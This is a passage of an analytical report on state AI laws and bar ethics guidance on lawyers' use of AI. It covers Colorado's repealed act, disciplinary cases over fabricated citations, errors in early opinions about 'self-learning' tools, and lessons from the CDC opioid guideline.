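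Federal pressure probably sped up Colorado's repeal but does not fully explain it. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the law, and legislators had already postponed it before the executive order. Their work group was also negotiating with companies that objected to the law's costs.

The dispute continued after the replacement. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. A developer worried about discrimination claims might alter accurate outputs, and the FTC reasons that this could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A state law that pushes developers to do so might therefore conflict with federal law. In the proposal, the FTC acknowledges Colorado's changes but objects that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

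That objection is weaker against the new act than the old one. The 2024 act created a new duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The new act mainly confirms that existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions, divides fault between developers and the companies that use their products, and voids contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else. If those provisions illegally pressure developers, ordinary state civil rights laws might too.

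The FTC's statement is itself soft law. It would give companies and states notice of how the agency reads Section 5, but courts would decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's. The comment period closed on July 31, and no final version seems to have followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), published while the xAI case was still pending, noted that the case might delay the new act's effective date of January 1, 2027.

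The federal government objected to Colorado's rules on discrimination. None of this pressure was aimed at NIST's framework, which a federal agency wrote, but the framework was removed from the statute because it was attached to those rules.

### What survives of the repealed text

Colorado's repeal had no legal effect on the other four laws, because each state had enacted its own text. But Colorado's law was the only one of the five that would have measured ordinary companies against a named framework. Texas protects companies that use a framework but does not require them to, California and New York regulate a small number of AI developers, and Montana's rule is limited to critical infrastructure. The Denver law firm could open an office in any of those states without having to consult NIST's framework.

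Some of Colorado's repealed wording is still in force in Montana. Both states' texts list the "latest version" of NIST's framework, then ISO's standard, then "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". Montana's drafters left out Colorado's condition that the other framework be strict enough. They also cited "ISO/IEC 4200" instead of 42001. The error appears in a committee amendment to the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), and nobody corrected it before it entered the state's code. ISO 4200 covers the dimensions of steel tubes, so a court would almost certainly read the reference as 42001. The mistake is good evidence that the legislators who voted for the list had not checked it closely.

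Other bills that copied this language never became law, or had not when Fryc compared them. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a company complies if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's S 1169 would require a risk management policy that conforms to NIST's framework or a standard the attorney general chooses. Fryc traces both bills' approach to Colorado's original act. Texas considered similar language before it passed HB 149. The earlier *H.B. No. 1709* also defined a "high-risk" system as one that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision".

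MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 33 bills in 2025 that resembled Colorado's law. Some sponsors may have worked from Connecticut's draft or the earlier bills behind it rather than from Colorado's law, just as ethics committees can reach the same wording through a shared source. The bills do not disappear when Colorado changes its law, but their sponsors can no longer cite Colorado as a state with such a law. Anyone who copies Colorado's current text will get a law with no framework in it.

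*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which copying existing rules simplifies the regulatory landscape but entrenches those rules. Colorado's experience suggests that the entrenchment can be weak when the first state acts quickly and companies strongly object. Any legislature can still use NIST's framework, whatever happens to a statute that cites it.

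Among the bills that Fryc groups with the surviving laws, proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability lawsuits if they follow outside standards. Texas offers a much smaller benefit because private parties cannot sue under its act at all. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah follow California's general wording and name no standard, though some would require companies to build standards into their safety plans instead of just describing their approach. General wording avoids errors like Montana's, but it lets each company choose which standards count.

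## How advisory guidance is used in discipline, lawsuits and insurance

Most AI guidance for lawyers is not backed by statute, so it has consequences for a lawyer only when a disciplinary office, court, insurer or client relies on it. In California, a federal appeals court has relied on the State Bar's guidance more openly than the State Bar's prosecutors have.

### Three disciplinary matters in California

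On April 13, 2026, the State Bar of California publicized three disciplinary matters over court papers that contained fabricated citations. Its Practical Guidance had advised lawyers for more than two years to review and correct what AI tools produce.

Such cases often reach the State Bar through a judge. California lawyers must generally report a court sanction of $1,000 or more, and judges can also refer lawyers for discipline. By January 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charotin included at least 186 cases with monetary sanctions and 70 that had gone to regulators, according to Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom*. In California, the State Bar's prosecutors bring charges in the State Bar Court, which recommends suspensions to the state supreme court.

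Sepideh Ardestani represented the plaintiff in a wage case and filed a motion that cited two nonexistent cases and misquoted or misdescribed others. Ardestani first blamed typographical errors and then handwritten notes. The federal judge imposed a $1,500 sanction. In the State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition*, Ardestani admitted violating Rule 1.1(a), on competence, and section 6106 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers acts of moral turpitude, dishonesty or corruption. The agreed penalty was a year's probation starting with a 30-day suspension, plus $1,000 and ten hours of classes on technology, at least five of them on AI.

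Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026) attributes the citations in all three matters to AI, and Mohebbi and Brewer also describe all three as involving AI misuse. But Ardestani denied that AI had caused the errors, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, and the stipulation leaves the cause unclear.

The State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026) against Steven Romeyn, a lawyer in a personal injury case, alleges that he filed a brief full of fabricated authority. In a declaration to the trial court, Romeyn pointed out that no statewide rule required lawyers to disclose their use of AI, and admitted that he had checked several of the citations but not all of them. The prosecutors did not need a disclosure rule, because they charged him with a lack of diligence under Rule 1.3(a) and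 with violating section 6106.

Two days later they charged Omid Khalifeh, who had represented the plaintiff in a trademark case. The judge's standing order required anyone who used generative AI for a brief to attach a declaration disclosing it and certifying that they had checked the result. According to the State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026), Khalifeh filed a brief that cited a nonexistent case and had no declaration, then swore to having independently verified the brief. The judge imposed a $3,500 sanction. The notice has six counts: one for competence, one for diligence, one for knowingly disobeying the standing order and three under section 6106.

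The judge's order on AI and the State Bar's AI guidance both applied to Khalifeh's brief, but only the order became the basis for a charge. The competence count is the closest to the guidance. It alleges that Khalifeh used AI without the "learning and skill" to use it effectively, and the guidance also treats understanding a tool as part of competence.

None of the three documents cites the guidance or the ABA's Opinion 512. The prosecutors had little reason to cite either, because the rules and section 6106 plainly cover invented cases. Citing guidance can also backfire, as Minnesota's discipline director learned in 2001 after basing a charge on an ethics opinion.

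The Ardestani stipulation does rely on another nonbinding text, California's standards for attorney sanctions, which recommend a range of penalties for each kind of misconduct. The state's supreme court gives those standards "great weight". The AI guidance has no such endorsement. For the length of the suspension, the parties relied on a 1991 case about a lawyer who attached forms that a client had signed in advance.

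California has disciplined other lawyers over AI. In February 2026, a Los Angeles lawyer agreed to discipline over invented quotations in appellate briefs (Konnath, 2026, *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*). A July case involved improper fees as well as AI misuse (Rynning, 2026, *LA eviction lawyer Dennis Block faces probation over AI misuse, client charges*). A State Bar judge has since doubted that a lawyer accused of filing AI-invented citations could ever qualify for the court's alternative discipline program (Law360, *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*).

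The State Bar's proposed comments on AI might change how prosecutors write these charges. Prosecutors would still have to charge a rule violation, because comments are not a basis for discipline under California's Rule 1.0(c), but they could cite a comment to explain the rule. Mohebbi and Brewer describe the proposed comments as reminders of existing duties. Daily Journal's *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice* therefore goes too far when it predicts that the comments will create "new grounds for attorney exposure".

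### A federal appeals court cites the guidance

In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, suspended two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, from practicing before it for six months. It also fined them $2,500 each, according to Toohey's *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*.

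Sethi had signed an asylum brief that cited two nonexistent cases. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's briefs, and the two lawyers did not normally check the citations. Rounds found the errors while preparing for oral argument, and Sethi told the court they were typographical. At the argument, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible. The court ruled for their clients anyway, then considered the lawyers' conduct.

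The judges cited California's guidance about half a dozen times. They used it to show that the duties of competence and diligence apply to lawyers who review AI drafts, and that competence requires more than removing false results. But they found violations only of the conduct rules and the court's own procedural rules.

They also had stronger authority for the same points, so the result would almost certainly have been the same without the guidance. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court held that lawyers must read the cases they cite. An advisory committee's note to the Ninth Circuit's rules explains that a lawyer who signs a filing takes responsibility for its accuracy, however the lawyer prepared it.

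The judges quoted the old version of the guidance, which the State Bar's trustees had replaced the month before. The new version words the quoted passages slightly differently. The change didn't affect this case, but withdrawn text can stay in a published decision long after it has been corrected.

Courts also influence the guidance. In *Noland*, the judges wrote that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". California's 2026 guidance includes that requirement, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*, so a judge who cites the guidance on this point will be citing a court decision secondhand.

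Sethi and Rounds told the court that their firm had a policy prohibiting AI. Having a clear AI policy is common advice, including from the ABA's committee, but the judges considered the policy irrelevant to whether the two had been honest about the errors. Sethi's trust in subordinates did not excuse signing a brief without reading the cases.

The penalty was heavy mainly because the lawyers gave false explanations. The judges wrote that they might have imposed a lighter one if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologized when they first corrected the brief. They also wrote that candor requires a lawyer who files hallucinated material to tell the court and the opponent immediately, describe the error and disclose how it happened. This instruction should matter more to lawyers than similar advice from a bar committee because the court can suspend those who ignore it.

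In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended Sethi for six months from practicing before it, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security because the Ninth Circuit had already suspended him. This practice is called reciprocal discipline. For an immigration lawyer, this suspension probably costs far more than a $2,500 fine.

Dishonesty also mattered in Ohio, where the state supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on November 24, 2026. The lawyer was dishonest about four hallucinated cases and committed other violations, including neglecting clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

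Fabricated citations are a poor test of the guidance because every committee gives the same advice about them and any lawyer knows not to cite a case that doesn't exist. None of these decisions or charges settles the questions that divide the committees, such as whether a lawyer needs consent to put a client's medical records into a secure AI tool. An ethics opinion would be more useful to a prosecutor on those questions, because the rules alone do not give a clear answer, but the lawyer could respond by citing another state's opinion that disagrees.

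### Guidance as evidence of negligence

A client who loses money because of a lawyer's mistake in using AI can also sue. The client must prove that the lawyer was less careful than a reasonable lawyer would have been, and that this caused the loss. Guidance can help the jury decide what a reasonable lawyer would have done.

Advisory guidance usually reaches the jury through an expert witness. A guideline is a statement made outside court, so the other side may object to it as hearsay. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(18) makes an exception for publications that an expert relies on and the court accepts as reliable authority. A lawyer may then read passages to the jury, which decides how much weight to give them. State courts have their own rules, and some are stricter.

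Courts accepted evidence of this kind long before generative AI. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), which Fryc cites, a girl had broken her leg on school playground equipment. The trial judge excluded national playground safety guidelines from evidence, and a South Carolina appeals court ordered a new trial. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida wrote that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

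Suppose a lawyer uses AI to summarize several hundred leases, tests it on a sample, as the ABA's committee allows in Opinion 512, and misses a renewal deadline in a lease that nobody checked. The client loses the property and sues. The client's expert could cite the Texas committee's advice to always verify AI responses, and the lawyer's expert could cite Opinion 512. A judge might well admit both, but neither would decide the case. The disagreement between the committees would help the lawyer because it suggests that reasonable lawyers differ on how much to check.

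Following a guideline does not guarantee protection. Fryc lists three product cases in which courts considering punitive damages did not accept a manufacturer's compliance with industry standards as enough to show good faith. In one, the company knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn customers. A minority of states also exclude evidence of industry standards in defective-product suits that do not require proof of negligence.

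Fryc goes further in the summary, claiming that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care in negligence and product cases. The analysis shows only that courts *can* use them. It cites seven cases, none of them for a court's use of NIST's framework or any other AI standard. Six concern a playground, a cruise line, a scaffold, two vehicles and a tire. The seventh, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is about AI, but Fryc cites it as an example of plaintiffs who argue that a chatbot is a defective product.

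The prediction is reasonable. The older cases did not depend on the kind of technology, so a judge who admits playground guidelines should have little trouble admitting AI guidelines. But a jury may still reject a guideline after it is admitted, so admission does not make it a baseline that every defendant must meet. The Ninth Circuit's order does not establish such a baseline either, because it enforced conduct rules and did not decide whether anyone had been negligent.

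### Malpractice insurance and client contracts

An insurer or client can make guidance binding by contract, without having to persuade a judge that it reflects ordinary care. Suppose an application for malpractice insurance asks whether a law firm has a written AI policy and verifies AI output, as many of the opinions advise. A firm that falsely answers yes could lose its coverage when a client sues, even if no disciplinary office ever looked at its use of AI, because insurers can often cancel a policy obtained through an important false statement.

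If an insurance policy excluded claims arising from generative AI, a firm would have to pay for a mistake involving AI itself, even if it had followed every ethics opinion.

A corporate client's contract with its outside lawyers could require them to follow Opinion 512, or to get written permission before entering the client's documents into any AI tool. A Texas lawyer would then need that client's consent, even though the state's ethics committee does not always require it. The contract could also settle the dispute over flat fees by stating who keeps the savings.

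Most of these contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how common such terms are. Insurers may also have different reasons to ask about AI than an ethics committee does. They pay for missed deadlines and lost cases, but malpractice policies typically do not cover fines or court sanctions, so the penalties in the California cases would cost them little.

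## Mistakes in early guidance and how they are corrected

Once courts, insurers and clients rely on an ethics opinion, its committee can no longer fix a mistake just by rewriting the opinion. Economists call this problem lock-in, in which an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even when people know of a better one. Two passages in the early AI opinions are useful tests: the description of "self-learning" tools, and the ABA's statement that tools built for lawyers may need less checking.

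### Why a flawed text can persist

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists kept it, although a faster layout existed, because they had already learned it and offices had already bought the machines. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered in 1990 that the evidence for the faster layout was weak. Their objection applies to ethics opinions too, since an old passage may survive because it is good enough.

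One convincing public test can end the information cascade described earlier, but it may not end lock-in, because people who already know about the mistake may still find it cheaper to leave it alone.

Some of the harm from flawed guidance comes from later texts that cite it. In its 2025 AI opinion, the Alaska Bar Association lists at least nine earlier documents that "reached similar conclusions", including Florida's opinion and the ABA's. If Florida withdrew its opinion, nobody would be responsible for updating the list.

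Mistakes in early guidance become harder to correct when law firms build policies on the guidance. Suppose a firm with offices in Florida, Mississippi and Texas decided in 2024 that no one may enter client information into a "self-learning" tool without the client's signed consent. It wrote a form, trained its staff and added a paragraph to its engagement letters. If the Texas committee then describes the technology more accurately, the firm could relax its policy only in its Texas office, so it will probably keep the old form everywhere.

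Committees also have little reason to revisit old advice, because they mostly answer lawyers' questions and few lawyers ask about something a committee has already answered. Some bodies do withdraw old advice, as the Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board did with most of its early opinions.

Advice that is too strict probably goes uncorrected longer than advice that is too lenient. A lawyer who gets an unnecessary consent form loses an hour, but no disciplinary case follows to expose the error. Lenient advice can lead to a sanctions order that other lawyers read. The strict early opinions on email were an exception because they interfered with daily work.

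### What the "self-learning" passage gets wrong

In its proposed opinion, The Florida Bar's committee wrote that a "self-learning" program "adds those inputs to its existing parameters" and that the datasets behind large language models "can include billions of parameters". For both statements it cited *8 Questions About Using AI Responsibly, Answered*, a May 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article for managers by Tsedal Neeley.

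Both statements misuse the word "parameters". A model's parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that its developer sets by training the model on a dataset of text. When a lawyer types a question into an ordinary chatbot, the model calculates a reply from its parameters and the text of the conversation. The parameters do not change, so the next customer gets the same model regardless of what the lawyer typed.

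The committee's worry is still reasonable. Daily Journal's *Consumer AI tools put confidentiality at risk* warns that companies running consumer chatbots may store what users type for a set period and that people may review it. If its terms allow, a company may also train a later version of the model on the stored text, and only then could the lawyer's words affect any parameters.

A model can reproduce text from its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document. So a stranger could in principle read a client's secrets in a chatbot's answer, but only if the company kept the text, trained on it and failed to remove the sensitive details, and someone then entered a prompt that made the model reproduce them.

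The loose wording leads lawyers to ask the vendor the wrong question. Suppose a firm asks whether a product is "self-learning", and the vendor truthfully answers no. The product may still store every file for a month and search the firm's documents to answer questions. A lawyer screened from a case could then receive facts from it, even though the model has not learned from the files. The firm would do better to ask what the vendor keeps, for how long, who can see it, whether the vendor may train on it, and which users' questions the tool may answer with it.

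### The duties built on it

Florida's recommendation on client consent does not depend on the mistake about parameters, and its vendor checks already cover whether the company keeps the data. The mistake had more influence on the committee's odd advice that lawyers should not try to access information other lawyers had given the AI. The committee based this advice on its opinion on metadata, but an ordinary chatbot gives users no way to browse other customers' conversations.

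The ABA's committee relied more heavily on the idea of "self-learning" tools. According to Muchman, it based its consent rule on the concern that the output of many such tools could lead "directly or indirectly" to disclosure. The rule therefore depends on a label that vendors use inconsistently, and the committee defined it loosely, describing the tools as learning from themselves as they take in more data. *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, by Zuva, a company that sells AI for reviewing contracts, says the passage seems "both scary and somewhat unclear" on a quick read. Zuva has an obvious interest in fewer consent forms, but it is right that the passage is somewhat unclear.

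The Mississippi Bar's committee similarly wrote that a tool will "learn" and evolve as its dataset grows. The opinion's confidentiality section was more careful, requiring consent only if a risk remained after precautions. Later, however, the opinion required consent whenever a lawyer gives confidential client information to a "third-party provider". Read literally, that covers almost any commercial AI product, including one whose contract forbids training.

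The idea has become less accurate as it has been repeated. Florida's committee told lawyers to find out whether a program is self-learning. *Florida Bar Advisory Opinion 24-1 Gives Green Light to Generative AI Use*, from the law firm Hinshaw, presents this as a fact about all such programs in a sentence that begins "Because generative AI is self-learning".

Several later texts are more exact. The State Bar of Texas' *Opinion 705* (February 2025) describes a self-learning program as storing what users enter in its "existing datasets". This is more accurate than Florida's version, though the opinion follows much of Florida's wording on the risk. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) concentrates on contracts. It advises lawyers that a vendor's promise of confidentiality is not enough by itself, because the terms have to satisfy the lawyer's own duty.

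The Alabama State Bar explained in May 2026 that business versions of chatbots typically come with a contract that forbids training on customers' data, while free versions generally do not. The Illinois ARDC questioned the consent requirement itself. Lawyers have not usually needed consent to process client information through an outside vendor, and the commission thought it plausible that the same should hold for third-party AI tools.

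These bodies wrote better descriptions without announcing that they were correcting Florida or the ABA, and the older descriptions stayed in circulation. The improvement has also been uneven. NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still attributes the risk to AI tools harvesting inputs to "learn". Alabama's guidance gives a clear account of contracts but then describes AI agents as systems that "evolve as they learn". An agent may well keep notes from one task to the next, but those notes are stored text that a firm can inspect and delete.

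Early mistakes cause a mild form of lock-in. New committees can describe the technology correctly, but lawyers in Florida and Mississippi still have to work with the old guidance.

### Legal tools and "less independent verification"

The ABA's committee wrote in Opinion 512 that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if a lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Mississippi's committee adopted the passage. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (May 4, 2026) calls the passage wrong.

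The article's strongest argument is that a lawyer's past experience with a research tool is a poor reason to check its output less. A lawyer may have used the tool for a year without seeing it invent a case, but the vendor can replace the model overnight. The ABA's committee knew how fast the technology was changing, and it cited the 2024 Stanford study that found error rates of 17% to 33%, which are hard to reconcile with less checking.

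In the study, researchers put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The figures therefore include answers that cite a real case for the wrong point, not just answers that invent cases. They also found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The tools built for lawyers made fewer mistakes, as the ABA's committee assumed, but one wrong answer in six is still far too many for a brief.

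Newer results weaken the assumption that AI products designed for lawyers need less checking than general chatbots. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products with ChatGPT and with practicing lawyers on about 200 questions. All four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and every product has probably changed since.

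The passage can be defended as conditional. The committee first said that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and its example of a task that may need less was generating ideas, which lawyers don't file in court. Alabama's bar reads Opinion 512 as strict and cites it for the point that submitting AI work without independent verification can violate the rules on competence and candor.

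Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that the ABA's committee also conceded the risks may change "in ways that would alter our conclusion". This concession is a good reason to forgive the committee, but it does not help a lawyer who reads the passage today. The passage had stood for 21 months when the criticism appeared.

The critic also objects to the ABA's advice on testing a tool with a sample of contracts. The committee did not say how large the sample should be, and the size matters a great deal. Suppose a lawyer has 400 leases, and the AI's summaries of 20 of them contain a serious error. If the lawyer checks 40 summaries chosen at random, the chance that none of the 20 bad ones is among them is

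(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (341/381) ≈ 0.115,

or about one in nine. If the lawyer checks 100, the chance falls below 1%. Either test fits the ABA's example. The calculation also assumes that the tool and the documents stay the same, so a lawyer who tests short leases and then uses the tool on long ones has learned much less.

National Law Review's proposed replacement would allow sampling for a first pass only if the test is recent and matches the tool, the documents and the stakes. It would not let lawyers check legal research less just because a tool is specialized or familiar. The proposal is better advice than the ABA's, although its general rule, that lawyers should verify "according to risk", is close to the ABA's opening sentence.

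The mistake may do little damage in court filings. Judges have punished lawyers for fabricated citations whatever tool they used, and a lawyer who pointed to Opinion 512 would also have to account for its warnings about candor. The passage is more likely to cause trouble in work that no judge sees, such as contract review, where a missed clause may go unnoticed for years.

### How California replaced its guidance

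California is the clearest case of a bar withdrawing its AI guidance and starting again. According to a State Bar of California memo, the trustees' chair ordered the first version on May 18, 2023, with a deadline that November. The bar met the deadline after six months of work. In its August 22, 2025 letter about moving the guidance into comments, the state supreme court also told the bar to consider advice on AI agents. The trustees approved the replacement on May 14, 2026, almost nine months after the court's letter and almost 30 months after the original.

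The court said in its letter that it wanted to make sure lawyers knew about the guidance. It did not identify any mistake. The bar's ethics committee reconvened its AI working group, added outside experts, watched live demonstrations of AI agents and reviewed the whole text. The trustees then voted to publish the new version and "depublish" the old one.

Mohebbi and Brewer gave the trustees a redline, a copy that marks every change. Many of the changes only replace "lawyer" with "attorney", which the State Bar of California changed back in the version it finally published, but others matter more.

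| Subject | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the advice | Guiding principles, not "best practices" | "The ethical duties required" when using these tools |
| First topic | Confidentiality | Competence |
| Anonymizing client information | Required | No mention |
| Security experts | Lawyers should consult them | Consulting them may be part of reasonable efforts |
| Vendor's use of client data | Lawyers should ensure the vendor does not share it or train on it | Lawyers should take reasonable steps to understand it, and not rely on marketing |
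| Adding human research to AI research | Suggested | No mention |
| Client's instructions about AI | Lawyers should review them | Lawyers must follow them |
| AI agents | No mention | Covered throughout |

The new version is firmer about what kind of document it is and more flexible about confidentiality. It keeps the two-column table and some of the earlier advice, including that lawyers cannot delegate professional judgment to AI and that competence takes more than removing false results. The drafters dropped "novelty" from the factors that determine what a lawyer must tell a client, which makes sense because they now describe the technology as ubiquitous.

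Mohebbi and Brewer's list of the main changes covers the additions on agents, billing, supervision and candor. It does not mention that the anonymization requirement, which in 2023 applied to every client and every tool, was dropped, so a lawyer who read only the summary would not know.

The revision improves on the "self-learning" idea without using the term. It warns that products "often" use what people enter to train or refine the AI, and that those that don't may still store or transmit the information insecurely. It also distinguishes a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time from a system with continuing access to a firm's email and files.

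But the revision also introduced an overly broad definition. The 2023 version covered generative AI and possibly older forms of AI. In the 2026 version, "generative artificial intelligence" includes any present or future "computational system that generates outputs, recommendations, or actions", which could describe a spreadsheet. A lawyer is unlikely to be disciplined for relying on a spreadsheet's arithmetic, but the definition makes it hard to tell which ordinary software the duties cover.

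California has replaced its November 2023 guidance, but the old wording remains in other documents. Texas's committee wrote that AI output "can be used as a starting point" and that a lawyer's duties require more than eliminating false results. Both points closely follow the 2023 guidance. California has deleted the first, but Texas's opinion still contains it and cites the November 2023 version by date. The Ninth Circuit's order suspending two lawyers also contains wording from the old version.

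The State Bar of California plans to revise the guidance periodically. Its *Ethics & Technology Resources* describes the guidance as a "living document" but sets no date for the next review. The last review followed a letter from the California Supreme Court. Some bodies, such as the ABA's committee, will never receive a prompt like that.

### The opioid guideline

Medicine has a well-documented case of voluntary advice that became hard to correct. In March 2016 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It was meant mainly for primary care doctors and excluded cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care.

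Two of the 12 recommendations in the CDC's opioid guideline contained numbers that were easy to copy. Under one, doctors should reassess carefully before raising a patient's dose to 50 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day, a measure that puts different opioids on one scale. They should avoid or carefully justify raising it to 90 MME, which equals 60 milligrams of oxycodone. Under the other, three days' supply or less would often be enough for acute pain, and more than seven would rarely be needed. The CDC placed the evidence for the acute pain advice in the weakest of its four categories.

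Legislatures and insurers turned the advice into limits. By October 2018, 33 states had enacted laws that set limits, guidance or requirements for opioid prescribing, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many capped a first prescription at seven days. Florida's limit was three days for most acute pain, or seven if the doctor documented the need. From January 2019, Medicare drug plans limited patients new to opioids to a seven-day first supply, and pharmacists had to consult the prescriber when a patient's total reached 90 MME.

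The CDC's guideline gave lawmakers federal numbers to use, but the CDC did not cause all of this. Massachusetts enacted its seven-day limit the day before the guideline came out, and some states had dose rules years earlier. Doctors were also already prescribing fewer opioids.

Some doctors quickly reduced the doses of patients on long-term opioids or stopped the drugs. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied about 114,000 patients on stable, relatively high doses between 2008 and 2019. After dose cuts, patients had 9.3 emergency visits or hospital stays for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 for the others. Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already in more danger, so the difference does not prove that the cuts caused the harm.

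Three people who helped write the CDC's 2016 opioid prescribing guideline warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2019 that some policies went beyond what they had recommended. The CDC published a new guideline in November 2022, after receiving about 5,500 public comments on a draft. It removed the specific doses and numbers of days from the recommendations, though the supporting text still discusses 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day, and it stated that the advice should not become an inflexible standard. The correction came more than six and a half years after the original guideline and three and a half years after the warning, and it could not change any state's law.

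The most relevant lesson for AI guidance is that people drop conditions when they copy advice. Others treated the CDC's "avoid or carefully justify" as a fixed limit, and a law firm turned Florida's question about self-learning programs into a statement about all of them. Even after the original is corrected, each copy stays wrong until whoever made it corrects it.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The AI opinions contain almost no numbers, and a pharmacy's computer can enforce a seven-day limit far more easily than anyone can enforce "reasonable efforts". The stakes also differ, because a patient who suddenly loses a painkiller may suffer the same day, while a lawyer who asks for an unnecessary consent form mostly loses time.

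California's SB 574 is the closest match, turning advice about protecting client information into a statutory ban. If the ban proves too strict, the State Bar cannot loosen it by revising its guidance, just as the CDC could not repeal Florida's three-day limit.

The harm from the CDC's guidance eventually showed up in data because researchers could count prescriptions, overdoses and hospital visits. Bar committees have no comparable data, because no one counts the clients whose secrets a consent form protected or the leases that a lawyer misread after a sample test. An ethics committee can rewrite its opinion in months, but it may have no way to learn that the opinion needs changing.

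## Whether guidance delays binding rules or prepares them

Guidance is easier to correct than a statute but harder to enforce, so it matters whether guidance makes binding rules more or less likely.

Guidance might delay binding rules, because judges and legislators who see that a professional body has dealt with a problem may stop asking for a law. If so, we would expect states with guidance to adopt binding rules later than similar states without it, opponents of a rule to cite the guidance as a reason to wait, and any rule that passes to be weak. Guidance might instead prepare binding rules by giving drafters text that professionals have already used. In that case, we would expect the rules to repeat the guidance's wording or distinctive choices, and the states that wrote guidance early to be among the first with rules.

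Guidance could delay binding rules in a state at one time and prepare them at another. It may also make little difference, and rules may come when something embarrassing happens in court.

### Research on voluntary measures

The best evidence for crowding out comes from research on companies. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled how companies can prevent a law by making enough voluntary improvements that campaigning for it is no longer worth the cost. Suppose a pollution law would be worth $30 million to the people who live near a group of factories, and a campaign to pass it would cost them $10 million. They would gain $20 million, so they campaign. If the factories first make voluntary cuts worth $21 million to the neighbors, the law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so no one campaigns and no law passes.

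The neighbors in this example are slightly better off than if they had fought for the law, because they get $21 million in benefits and spend nothing. The factories avoid the last and probably most expensive part of the cleanup. Crowding out is therefore not always bad for the people the law would have protected.

The economists tested part of the theory with data on toxic chemical releases in American states from 1988 to 1992. Releases fell faster in states where environmental groups had more members, as one would expect if companies were responding to a threat of regulation. The data cannot show which laws would have passed if the companies had done nothing.

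Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental regulation. All three groups were less inclined to seek stricter government rules when companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programs than when they had adopted none, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. These are stated preferences, though, and an official who tells a researcher that a law is unnecessary may still vote for one after a scandal.

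A factory in one of these programs can cut its emissions, but an ethics opinion only explains duties that lawyers already have. An opinion should therefore reduce demand for a new rule mainly by persuading people that the old rules are enough. The insurance regulators' case fits the research better, since some of them wanted to learn from the NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire before deciding on a model law.

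### Why professional bodies choose guidance

Ethics committees can often issue only guidance, because binding rules must come from a court or legislature. Bodies that can do either tend to prefer guidance because it is faster and avoids formal rulemaking. The State Bar of California produced its first AI guidance within six months of the trustees' request, but its proposed comments to the conduct rules will have taken almost 17 months just to reach the end of their third comment period.

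Courts can also act quickly. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rule on court filings without first asking for comments, and the change took effect 18 days later.

Antitrust law gives boards another reason to be careful. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because practicing dentists controlled it, with six of its eight seats, and the state did not actively supervise it. The board had sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening and warning that they might be committing a crime. A board is much less likely to be sued for recommending something to its own licensees than for shutting out competitors, as Teladoc accused the Texas Medical Board of doing when it sued.

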